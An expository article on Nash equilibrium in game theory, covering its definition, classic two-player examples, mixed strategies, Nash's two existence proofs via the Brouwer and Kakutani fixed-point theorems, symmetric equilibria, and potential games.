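# Nash equilibrium in strategic games: existence, number and interpretation as a steady state

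## Strategic games and the definition of Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each participant in an interaction, such that no participant can gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. It is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. It is named after John Nash, the American mathematician who defined it in 1950. Economists apply it to prices and auctions, political scientists to elections, and biologists to animals that fight over food.

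The French mathematician Augustin Cournot used the idea of Nash equilibrium in 1838, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined two owners of identical springs who supply the same market, each choosing independently how much to sell, and found the point at which each owner's output is the most profitable given the other's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory as a field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They solved two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but analyzed larger games through the coalitions that players might form. Nash, then a graduate student at Princeton, dropped both the zero-sum restriction and the coalitions. He defined equilibrium for any number of players in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), and worked out the theory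 in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). Historians still disagree about how much credit Cournot deserves. In *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, Myerson (1999) argues that Cournot solved particular models and never stated the general method. In *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, Streb (2015) agrees that Cournot's work was less general but maintains that the solution concept is the same.

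### Players, actions and preferences

A strategic game, also called a game in strategic or normal form, consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over action profiles. An action profile is a list of actions, one for each player. Preferences are over whole profiles because a player may care what the others do. Osborne (2005) observes in *Strategic and extensive games* that if players cared only about their own actions, the model would just be a collection of separate one-person decisions.

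Preferences in this basic model are ordinal, meaning they rank the profiles but don't measure how much better one profile is than another. A payoff function assigns each profile a number, with higher numbers for profiles the player prefers. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, points out that if a player prefers profile *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences as well as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2. Any change to the numbers that preserves their order leaves the game unchanged.

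Each player picks an action once and for all, without knowing what anyone else has picked. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous even if they are made at different times. For example, two firms that set their prices a week apart move simultaneously if neither learns the other's price before setting its own.

An action can also be a conditional plan, such as "buy 100 shares if the stock falls below ten dollars, and otherwise buy none". Myerson traces this device to the mathematician Émile Borel and to von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that a player in a game of many moves can write out, before play begins, a plan covering every situation that might come up. Nobody has observed anything at that point, so the players choose their plans independently, and the game reduces to one round of simultaneous choices. This reduction sets aside any complications that arise when players can revise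 their plans as events unfold.

The standard model also assumes complete information, meaning that the players know the game, including one another's preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Introduction to Game Theory*, imagine people at terminals in different places. They hear a public description of everyone's possible actions and payoffs, each send one message to a central computer, and learn the result only when all the messages are in. The economist John Harsanyi extended the theory to players who are unsure of one another's preferences.

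### The equilibrium condition

Write $a^*$ for an action profile, $u_i$ for the payoff function of player $i$, and $(a_i, a^*_{-i})$ for the profile in which player $i$ switches to the action $a_i$ while everybody else keeps to $a^*$. The profile $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(a^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i \text{ of player } i.$$

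Showing that a profile is an equilibrium requires checking every alternative action for every player, while finding one player with a better action is enough to show that it is not.

The inequality requires each player's action to be best given what the others actually do, so it assumes that players who choose rationally hold correct beliefs about the others' actions. In the most common interpretation, they get those beliefs from experience with the game. The inequality does not refer to what players know about one another's preferences.

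### Four games

Games with two players and two actions each illustrate most of the condition's implications. In the tables below, player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay quiet, each serves one year for a minor offence. If only one informs on the other ("finks"), the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both fink, each serves three years.

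| | Quiet | Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Fink** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Quiet, Quiet) is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to Fink. At (Quiet, Fink), player 1 can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to Fink, and at (Fink, Quiet), player 2 can do the same. Only (Fink, Fink) is an equilibrium, because a player who alone switched to Quiet would reduce their payoff from 1 to 0. The game is unusual in that Fink is the better action whatever the other suspect does. In most games, a player's equilibrium action is best against the others' equilibrium actions but may be poor against other actions.

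The payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, so suspects who care about each other are playing a different game. Osborne sets an exercise in which the numbers in the table are amounts of money and each player also values what the other receives. If both value the other's money as highly as their own, each gets a payoff of 4 when both stay quiet, 3 when exactly one finks, and 2 when both fink. Quiet is then the better action whatever the other player does.

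In Bach or Stravinsky two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The profile (Bach, Bach) is an equilibrium because switching alone would lower player 1's payoff from 2 to 0 and player 2's from 1 to 0. So is (Stravinsky, Stravinsky), where switching alone would lower player 1's payoff from 1 to 0 and player 2's from 2 to 0. Neither mismatched profile is an equilibrium, because player 1 can gain 1 by switching from (Bach, Stravinsky) and 2 by switching from (Stravinsky, Bach).

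The Stag Hunt comes from a sentence in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 *Discourse* on inequality. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

(Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to Hare falls from 4 to 3. (Hare, Hare) is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to Stag falls from 3 to 0. (Stag, Hare) is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would rise from 0 to 3 by switching to Hare, and player 2 would rise from 3 to 4 by switching to Stag. If both switched at once, they would reach (Hare, Stag), where they have the same incentives with the roles reversed.

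Matching Pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Player 2 gains by switching at (Head, Head) and (Tail, Tail), and player 1 gains by switching at (Head, Tail) and (Tail, Head). The game therefore has no equilibrium in which each player picks one side with certainty.

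### Joint moves, efficiency and ties

Both hunters prefer (Stag, Stag) to (Hare, Hare), but (Hare, Hare) is still a Nash equilibrium because the definition considers only one player's change at a time. Two hunters who could switch together would leave (Hare, Hare), just as two suspects who could bind each other to silence would leave (Fink, Fink). Nash excluded such joint moves on purpose, basing the theory on "the absence of coalitions", with each participant acting "without collaboration or communication". For situations where people do negotiate, Nash proposed including the negotiation in the model, so that each offer or promise becomes a move in a larger game, and then looking for the equilibria of that game.

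A Nash equilibrium need not be good for any player. In the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are worse off than in another outcome of the game. The four games also show that a game can have one equilibrium, several or none. When there are several, as in Bach or Stravinsky, the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

The inequality in the definition is weak, so a player in equilibrium may have another action that does equally well. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating alone, that is, if $u_i(a^*) > u_i(a_i, a^*_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every action $a_i$ other than $a_i^*$. All five equilibria found so far are strict. Osborne's example of an election between candidates A and B has a non-strict one. The number of voters is odd, nobody abstains, and a majority prefers A. If there are at least three voters and all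 of them vote for B, no single voter can change the result by switching. Nobody gains or loses by deviating, so the profile is an equilibrium. It is a strange one because A's supporters are using an action that can never help them and could hurt them.

Nash had already noticed the problem and listed a small game with an equilibrium of this sort as "an example of instability". Excluding all non-strict equilibria would go too far, because it would leave some games with no equilibrium. Osborne constructs one such game, with six cells and a single equilibrium that is non-strict.

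### Best responses and fixed points

Checking cell by cell becomes hopeless when players have many actions. A second form of the definition is more useful there. An action is a best response for a player if it is at least as good as any other action, given what the others do. Let $A_i$ be the set of player $i$'s actions. The set of best responses to the others' actions $a_{-i}$ is

$$B_i(a_{-i}) = \{a_i \in A_i : u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \text{ for all } a_i' \in A_i\}.$$

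This is a set and not a single action because several actions may tie for best. A rule that assigns a set to each point is a correspondence. Now collect the players' best responses into one joint correspondence, $B(a) = B_1(a_{-1}) \times \dots \times B_n(a_{-n})$, which takes a profile $a$ and returns every profile made up of best responses to it. A Nash equilibrium is a profile with

$$a^* \in B(a^*),$$

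which mathematicians call a fixed point of $B$. Nash introduced the concept in this form. One profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $B$ sends every cell to (Fink, Fink), including (Fink, Fink) itself. In Bach or Stravinsky, it fixes the two matched cells and swaps the two mismatched ones. In Matching Pennies, it sends (Head, Head) to (Head, Tail), then to (Tail, Tail), then to (Tail, Head), and back to (Head, Head), so it has no fixed point.

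### A duopoly with numbers

Cournot's problem shows the method at work on a game with a continuum of actions. In an example from Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, two firms make the same good at a cost of 30 per unit. Each chooses an output, which may be any nonnegative number. If the outputs are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the good sells at a price of $120 - y_1 - y_2$. Firm 1's profit is therefore

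$$y_1(120 - y_1 - y_2) - 30y_1 = y_1(90 - y_1 - y_2).$$

Holding $y_2$ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $y_1$ to zero gives $90 - 2y_1 - y_2 = 0$, so firm 1's best response is $b_1(y_2) = (90 - y_2)/2$ as long as $y_2$ is at most 90. The more firm 2 produces, the less firm 1 wants to produce. By the same calculation, $b_2(y_1) = (90 - y_1)/2$. On a graph these are two straight lines, and an equilibrium is a point where they cross. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $y_1 = 30$ and then $y_2 = 30$. The price is 60 and each firm earns 900. As a check, a firm that faces an output of 30 and produces $y$ earns $y(60 - y)$, which is 900 when $y = 30$ and 899 when $y$ is 29 or 31.

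The firms would earn more if they colluded. A monopolist with the same costs would produce 45 in total and sell at 75, so two firms that split this output would each produce 22.5 and earn 1,012.5. But the best response to 22.5 is 33.75, so a firm that cheated would earn about 1,139 and leave the other with about 759. Cournot wrote that the arrangement that suits both producers best "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement". Streb connects this to later theory by restricting each firm to two outputs, the collusive one and the equilibrium one, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the numbers used here, the firms earn 1,012.5 each if both hold back and 900 each if neither does, while if only one holds back it earns 843.75 and its rival 1,125. Buyers do better when the firms fail to collude, though not as well as under full competition, which would raise output to 90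 and lower the price to 30.

### Mixed strategies

Anyone who has played Matching Pennies knows that the sensible thing is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is an action that the player chooses with certainty. If each player $j$ draws an action independently from a distribution $\alpha_j$, player $i$'s expected payoff is the average of $u_i$ over all profiles, weighted by their probabilities:

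$$U_i(\alpha) = \sum_a \alpha_1(a_1) \cdots \alpha_n(a_n)\, u_i(a).$$

The equilibrium condition is the same, with $U_i$ replacing $u_i$ and mixed strategies replacing actions. An equilibrium is pure if no player randomizes and mixed otherwise.

Ordinal preferences no longer suffice, because a player who faces randomizing opponents has to choose between lotteries, and a ranking of sure outcomes does not determine a ranking of lotteries over them. In the Stag Hunt, for example, Osborne's table has payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 where the table above has 4, 3 and 0. Both tables rank the outcomes identically, so they represent the same ordinal game. Suppose the other hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.6. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hunting the stag yields 2.4 on average and the hare yields 3, so the hare is better. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the stag yields 1.2 on average and the hare yields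 1, so the stag is better.

The payoffs must therefore reflect players' attitudes to risk. According to Myerson, this troubled von Neumann because economists of the time regarded utility as purely ordinal, and he first avoided the problem by treating payoffs as sums of money. In 1947, in the second edition of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave conditions on a person's choices among lotteries under which that person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some payoff function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so one may add a constant to all of a player's payoffs or multiply them by a positive number, but not widen some gaps between payoffs more than others. Osborne shows that the pure equilibria, however, are the same under every payoff function that fits each player's ranking of the outcomes, whether or not players may randomize.

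A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs to the actions in the mix, so the strategy is a best response only if each of those actions is also a best response. A player who randomizes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent among those actions, which is why a mixed equilibrium is never strict.

The same fact makes mixed equilibria easy to compute. In Matching Pennies, let player 2 show Head with probability $q$. Player 1 then expects $2q - 1$ from Head and $1 - 2q$ from Tail. If $q$ is above one half, player 1's only best response is Head, but player 2 would then always show Tail, making $q$ zero, a contradiction. A value below one half fails in the same way, so $q$ must be one half. A parallel argument shows that player 1 must also show Head with probability one half. Each player then expects 0 from either action and has no reason to change. Matching Pennies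 therefore has a mixed equilibrium, and Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has one too.

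## Why every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies

A game is finite if it has finitely many players and actions. By Nash's existence theorem, every such game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, which may be pure. Von Neumann had already proved an equivalent result for two-person zero-sum games. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that Nash had the result within fourteen months of arriving at Princeton, and that the proof was complete by page 6 of his 27-page thesis.

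Nash published two proofs. Each constructs a map on mixed-strategy profiles whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria, then uses a theorem from topology to show that a fixed point exists. The 1951 proof is longer but needs only ordinary functions, and Nash called it "a considerable improvement" on the first.

### The proof of 1951

Take any profile $\alpha$ of mixed strategies, whether or not it is an equilibrium. For each player $i$ and each action $a_i$, work out how much the player would gain by switching to $a_i$ with certainty while the others keep to $\alpha$. If the switch would bring a loss, count the gain as zero:

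$$g_i(a_i) = \max\bigl(0,\; U_i(a_i, \alpha_{-i}) - U_i(\alpha)\bigr).$$

Now add each gain to the probability that the player currently gives the action. The results may sum to more than 1, so divide them by their total:

$$\alpha_i'(a_i) = \frac{\alpha_i(a_i) + g_i(a_i)}{1 + \sum_{b} g_i(b)},$$

where the sum runs over all of player $i$'s actions. Doing this for every player at once turns the profile $\alpha$ into a new profile $\alpha'$. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, call this a "better response map". It moves probability toward actions that do better than the player's current strategy, but it doesn't jump to the best one.

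Suppose both players show Head in Matching Pennies. Player 1 wins a dollar and would lose one by switching to Tail, so both of player 1's gains are zero and player 1's probabilities don't change. Player 2 loses a dollar and would win one by switching to Tail, so player 2's gain is 2 from Tail and 0 from Head. Player 2's new probabilities are $(1 + 0)/(1 + 2) = 1/3$ for Head and $(0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3$ for Tail.

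The map adds a payoff to a probability, so how far it moves a player depends on the unit of payoff, which is arbitrary. Measuring the payoffs in cents would make it move player 2 much further toward Tail. The proof still holds because it depends only on which gains are zero, and the choice of unit does not affect that.

If $\alpha$ is an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching actions. Every $g_i(a_i)$ is then zero, so the formula reduces to $\alpha_i'(a_i) = \alpha_i(a_i)$ and the map leaves $\alpha$ unchanged.

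Conversely, suppose the map leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. Player $i$'s expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs to the actions the player uses with positive probability, so at least one of these actions, say $c$, does no better than the average. Its gain is zero, so its new probability is $\alpha_i(c)$ divided by $1 + \sum_b g_i(b)$. This equals the old probability only if the sum is zero, so all of player $i$'s gains are zero. No pure action therefore improves on player $i$'s current strategy, and no mixed strategy does either, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs to pure actions. The same holds for every other player, so $\alpha$ is an equilibrium.

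We still have to show that the map leaves some profile unchanged. Nash did this with a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer had proved some forty years earlier. Let $D$ be a nonempty set of points in Euclidean space that is bounded, closed (it includes its edge) and convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). If $f$ is a continuous function that sends every point of $D$ to a point of $D$, then $f(x) = x$ for at least one $x$ in $D$.

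In one dimension this is easy to see. Let $f$ be a continuous function from the interval $[0, 1]$ to itself. The difference $f(x) - x$ cannot be negative at $x = 0$ or positive at $x = 1$. Since it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere, and at that point $f(x) = x$. For two dimensions, suppose one sheet of paper lies flat on a table, and an identical sheet is crumpled without tearing and placed on top so that no part sticks out over the edge. Brouwer's theorem implies that some point of the crumpled sheet lies directly above the matching point of the flat one. The proof is much harder in two or more dimensions.

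The set of mixed strategy profiles is bounded, closed and convex, as Brouwer's theorem requires. In Matching Pennies, a profile consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, the players' probabilities of Head, so the set is a square. A player with three actions has a triangle of mixed strategies instead of an interval, and each further action adds a dimension. Nash's map is also continuous, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities, replacing negative numbers by zero produces kinks but no jumps, and the denominator is never less than 1. By Brouwer's theorem, the map therefore has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

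The argument fails if players cannot randomize. In Matching Pennies, the pure profiles are only the four corners of the square. They do not form a convex set, and a map that sends each corner to the next has no fixed point.

### Existence is not a route to equilibrium

Nash's theorem does not imply that applying his map repeatedly leads to an equilibrium, even though the map looks like a description of players who keep adjusting toward better actions. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes the proof as non-constructive because it shows that a fixed point exists without giving a way to reach it.

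In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated applications of the map do at least approach the equilibrium. If both suspects stay quiet with probability $p$, each would gain $p$ by switching to Fink, so the map changes the probability of Quiet to $p/(1 + p)$. Starting from $p = 1$, the probability falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, approaching zero but never reaching it.

The map behaves worse in Matching Pennies, where applying it repeatedly ends in a cycle of eight profiles, a result of Becker and colleagues that Hofbauer reports in *Game Dynamics*. Each row of the table gives the two players' probabilities of Head, and the map sends each row to the next and the last row back to the first.

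| Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 |

Players who start at (Head, Head) spiral in toward this cycle and then go round it, never settling at the equilibrium, where each plays Head with probability one half. According to Hofbauer, players who take smaller steps still end up circling the equilibrium, on a closed curve that shrinks with the step size. Other adjustment rules do better in this game, but Milionis and colleagues prove that in some games every continuous rule that determines the next profile from the current one fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points.

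### The proof of 1950

The first proof needs no specially constructed map because it works directly with the joint best-response correspondence $B$, whose fixed points are by definition the equilibria. However, Brouwer's theorem does not apply to $B$, because $B$ returns sets rather than single points.

Shizuo Kakutani had published a suitable theorem in 1941. Suppose that $X$ is a nonempty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex set in Euclidean space, and that $f$ assigns to each point $x$ of $X$ a nonempty convex subset $f(x)$ of $X$. Suppose also that $f$ has a closed graph: if $y_n$ belongs to $f(x_n)$ for every $n$, and $x_n$ approaches $x$ while $y_n$ approaches $y$, then $y$ belongs to $f(x)$. Then some $x$ in $X$ belongs to $f(x)$.

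Nash credited the mathematician David Gale with suggesting that he use this theorem. The economist Gerard Debreu later traced the theorem to a lemma that von Neumann had proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth. Debreu (1975) called Kakutani's version "the most powerful tool for proofs of existence in economics" and described Nash's note as its first use on a problem of social equilibrium.

$B$ satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The set of mixed profiles is compact and convex, as before. Each player has finitely many actions, so at least one is best against any given profile, and $B$ never gives an empty set. A player's best responses are all the mixtures of the actions that tie for best. Any mixture of two such mixtures is another one, so the set is convex. The graph is closed because expected payoffs are continuous. Suppose one sequence of profiles consists of best responses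 to another, and both sequences converge. If a player had a better strategy at the limit, that strategy would already have been better late enough in the sequences, which is impossible. The theorem therefore gives a profile that belongs to its own set of best responses.

Osborne and Rubinstein show that none of the conditions can be dropped by giving, for each one, a small example of a map that satisfies the others but has no fixed point.

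| Condition that fails | Map | Why there is no fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ is compact | $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints | $x^2 = x$ only at 0 and 1, which are missing |
| $X$ is convex | A quarter turn of a circle (the curve, not the disc inside it) | Every point moves, and the centre, which would stay put, is not in the set |
| Each $f(x)$ is convex | On the interval from 0 to 1, $f(x)$ is 1 below 1/2, 0 above it, and the pair {0, 1} at 1/2 | The only place where the graph could cross the diagonal is 1/2, and 1/2 is not in the pair |
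| The graph is closed | On the same interval, $f(x) = 1 - x$, except that $f(1/2) = 0$ | $1 - x = x$ only at 1/2, where the map takes another value |

The third map has a counterpart in Matching Pennies. If player 1 shows Head with probability $x$, player 2's best response is Head when $x$ is below one half and Tail when it is above. At exactly one half, player 2 is indifferent. If player 2 could choose only Head or Tail, the best-response probabilities of Head at that point would be {0, 1}, with a gap in the middle. Mixed strategies fill the gap, because every probability between 0 and 1 is then a best response. On a graph, player 2's best responses form an unbroken line with a vertical stretch at one half. Player 1's form a similar line with a horizontal stretch, and the two lines cross at the centre of the square.

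### The indifference condition

Neither proof identifies the equilibrium. To find it, one can use a condition that Nash stated just before the 1951 proof. A profile is an equilibrium if and only if each player uses only actions that earn the highest payoff available against the others' strategies. Players must therefore be indifferent among the actions they use, and no unused action can give them a higher payoff.

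These requirements let us find an equilibrium using algebra. We guess which actions each player uses, solve for the probabilities that equalize the payoffs to those actions, and check that no probability is negative and no unused action gives a higher payoff. But there may be many guesses to try. If two players have ten actions each, each player can use any of 1,023 combinations of actions, which gives over a million pairs.

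With two actions each, a single formula covers the case in which both players randomize. Let player 1's payoffs be $a$ and $b$ in the first row of the table and $c$ and $d$ in the second, and let $q$ be the probability that player 2 chooses the first column. Player 1 is indifferent between the rows if $qa + (1-q)b = qc + (1-q)d$, which gives

$$q = \frac{d - b}{(a - c) + (d - b)},$$

provided that the denominator is not zero and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. In Matching Pennies, $a$ and $d$ are 1 while $b$ and $c$ are −1, so the formula gives the one half found earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the denominator is zero because Fink is better than Quiet by the same amount whatever the other suspect does, so no probability can make a suspect indifferent.

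In Bach or Stravinsky, if player 2 chooses Bach with probability $q$, player 1 expects $2q$ from Bach and $1 - q$ from Stravinsky, which are equal when $q = 1/3$. If player 1 chooses Bach with probability $p$, player 2 expects $p$ from Bach and $2(1 - p)$ from Stravinsky, which are equal when $p = 2/3$. The game therefore has a mixed equilibrium in addition to its two pure ones, in which each player goes to their own favourite concert with probability 2/3 and to the other with probability 1/3. They meet with probability $2/3 \times 1/3 + 1/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. Both do worse than in either pure equilibrium, where each player gets at least 1. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, notes that game theorists generally regard this kind of equilibrium as implausible, partly for that reason.

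The requirement about unused actions matters once a player has a third option. Suppose player 1 could also stay at home for a sure payoff of 1. The probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 would still make player 1 indifferent between the two concerts, but staying at home would be better than either, so the profile would no longer be an equilibrium.

### Why a player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs

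The formula for player 2's probability $q$ contains only player 1's payoffs, because in a mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game each player's probabilities keep the other player indifferent. Nachbar warns that a common mistake is to calculate the probabilities correctly and then assign them to the wrong players.

Suppose player 1's payoff from hearing Bach together rises from 2 to 5. Surprisingly, player 1 still chooses Bach with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, because player 2's payoffs have not changed. Player 1 is now indifferent when $5q = 1 - q$, so $q$, player 2's probability of choosing Bach, falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If player 2 kept to 1/3, player 1 would strictly prefer Bach and would stop randomizing.

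The equations give an indifferent player no reason to choose exactly the probabilities that keep the other player indifferent too. Whether this is a serious problem depends on what a mixed strategy represents, which need not be a person tossing a coin.

### Symmetric equilibria

Nash also proved in his 1951 paper that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. A symmetry of a game relabels the actions, and possibly the players along with them, without changing any payoffs. A profile is symmetric if every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged.

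The proof reuses the map from the existence theorem. The map depends only on payoffs and probabilities, not on labels, so it sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a closed and convex set, which is nonempty because it contains the profile in which every player gives equal probability to all of their actions. Brouwer's theorem therefore applies to this smaller set, and the resulting fixed point is a symmetric equilibrium.

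The theorem can sometimes be used to find an equilibrium without calculation. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, replacing rock by paper, paper by scissors and scissors by rock for both players does not change who wins. The only profile this relabelling leaves unchanged is the one in which both players play each action with probability one third, so that profile must be an equilibrium.

The most common application is to two-player games in which both players have the same actions and exchanging their roles changes nothing. The theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, though that strategy may have to be mixed. An example is Hawk–Dove, in which two animals contest some prey and each can be aggressive or give way. Osborne and Rubinstein use these payoffs:

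| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Hawk** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In both pure equilibria, one animal plays Hawk and the other plays Dove, so the animals behave differently although nothing in the game distinguishes them. In the symmetric equilibrium, each plays Dove with the same probability $d$. The expected payoff is $3d + (1 - d)$ from Dove and $4d$ from Hawk. These are equal when $d = 1/2$, which gives each animal an expected payoff of 2.

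Bach or Stravinsky also has a symmetry, which exchanges the two players and the two concerts at the same time. This exchange turns each pure equilibrium into the other, so neither is symmetric. Only the mixed equilibrium is symmetric, but in it the players go to different concerts more than half the time.

### Infinitely many actions

Many economic models let a player choose any price or quantity within a range, so Nash's theorem does not cover them, but two other kinds of existence theorem do.

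Osborne and Rubinstein state that a game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in pure strategies if each player's set of actions is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a Euclidean space, and each player's preferences are continuous and are quasi-concave in the player's own action. Quasi-concave means that, for any fixed choice by the others, the actions at least as good as any given action form a convex set. When an action is a single number, this rules out a payoff with two separate peaks.

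The proof follows Nash's note of 1950, with actions in place of mixed strategies. Compactness and continuity ensure that a best response exists, quasi-concavity makes the set of best responses convex, and continuity gives a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. Economists usually credit the result to separate papers published in 1952 by Debreu and the mathematicians Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. Debreu's version was more general in one respect, because it let the actions open to one player depend on what the others chose.

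The duopoly with costs of 30 per unit satisfies the conditions if we limit each firm's output to the interval from 0 to 90. Without a limit, the set of outputs is unbounded, because a firm can produce any nonnegative amount. This limit doesn't change the equilibria, because a firm that produces more than 90 loses money whatever its rival does. On this interval, firm 1's profit $y_1(90 - y_1 - y_2)$ has a single peak for every $y_2$. The theorem therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

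This theorem is as deep as Brouwer's, because it implies Brouwer's theorem. Nachbar points out that any continuous function $f$ from a compact convex set to itself defines a game whose equilibria give the fixed points of $f$. In one such game, player 1 chooses a point $x$ to be as close as possible to player 2's point $y$, while player 2 chooses $y$ to be as close as possible to $f(x)$. In equilibrium $x = y$ and $y = f(x)$, so $x = f(x)$.

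The other kind of theorem drops quasi-concavity but lets players randomize. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Quasi-concavity is unnecessary because any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. But probability distributions over infinitely many actions lie in an infinite-dimensional space, so Glicksberg had to extend Kakutani's theorem to more general spaces.

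Nachbar outlines another proof, which replaces each player's set of actions with a finite grid, applies Nash's theorem to get an equilibrium, and repeats this with finer and finer grids. Compactness guarantees that some sequence of these equilibria converges, and continuity of the payoffs ensures that the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

Some games have an equilibrium only if players can randomize. In one pursuit game, two players each choose a point on a road one kilometre long. Player 1 wants to minimize the square of the distance between them, and player 2 wants to maximize it. There is no pure equilibrium, because player 1 would always move to player 2's position and player 2 would then move away. Player 2's payoff is not quasi-concave, since when player 1 stands in the middle, both ends of the road are better for player 2 than any point between them. In a mixed equilibrium,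 player 1 stands in the middle and player 2 chooses each end with probability one half. Player 1 cannot do better, because the middle minimizes the average squared distance to the two ends, and player 2 cannot do better, because no point is further from the middle than the ends.

Glicksberg's theorem still requires compact action sets and continuous payoffs, and many economic models lack one or the other. In Nachbar's example, two firms compete by setting prices, and a firm that undercuts its rival by a cent takes the whole market, so its profit jumps. Such a model may still have an equilibrium, but these theorems do not guarantee one.

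## When a pure equilibrium exists and when a game has no equilibrium

Nash's theorem assumes that players can randomize, and some games, such as Matching Pennies, have no equilibrium otherwise. Many others have a pure equilibrium, and two large families of games, one typified by traffic congestion and the other by price competition, always have one, even when actions are discrete. However, some games with infinitely many actions have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies.

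### Potential games

Suppose four drivers choose independently between two roads each morning, and each wants the shortest trip. The trip takes $10k$ minutes on road A and $22 + 5k$ minutes on road B, where $k$ is the number of cars on the chosen road.

| Cars on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Potential | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 42 | 138 | 168 |
| 1 | 10 | 37 | 106 | 121 |
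| 2 | 20 | 32 | 89 | 104 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 87 | 117 |
| 4 | 40 | – | 100 | 160 |

The potential is the sum of the minutes that each car would take at the moment it joins its road, with the cars added one at a time. With three cars on A and one on B, the potential is 10 + 20 + 30 + 27 = 87.

If all four drivers are on A, one who moves to B cuts their trip by 13 minutes, from 40 to 27. The potential also falls by 13, from 100 to 87. The two changes always match, because we can count the driver who moves as the last car to have joined A. The move then replaces the 40 in the sum with 27 and leaves the other terms unchanged.

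The potential can be used to prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose drivers start from any profile and switch one at a time, each only when switching shortens their own trip. Every switch lowers the potential, so no profile can occur twice. Since there are only 16 profiles, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium, where no driver gains by switching alone. In this game, that equilibrium has three cars on A and one on B.

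Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that the argument works for any finite number of players and roads, as long as the cost of using a road depends only on how many people use it. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the general class. A game is a potential game if there is a single function $P$ on action profiles such that

$$P(a_i', a_{-i}) - P(a) = u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)$$

for every player $i$, every profile $a$ and every alternative action $a_i'$. (For the drivers, payoffs are minutes with a minus sign, so $P$ is minus the potential in the table.) Any profile that maximizes $P$ is a pure equilibrium. The Cournot duopoly with costs of 30 per unit is a potential game with $P = 90(y_1 + y_2) - y_1^2 - y_2^2 - y_1y_2$, which is highest at the equilibrium outputs of 30 each. Matching Pennies has no potential, because its improving switches lead round the four cells and back to the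 start, and no function can rise at every step of a closed loop.

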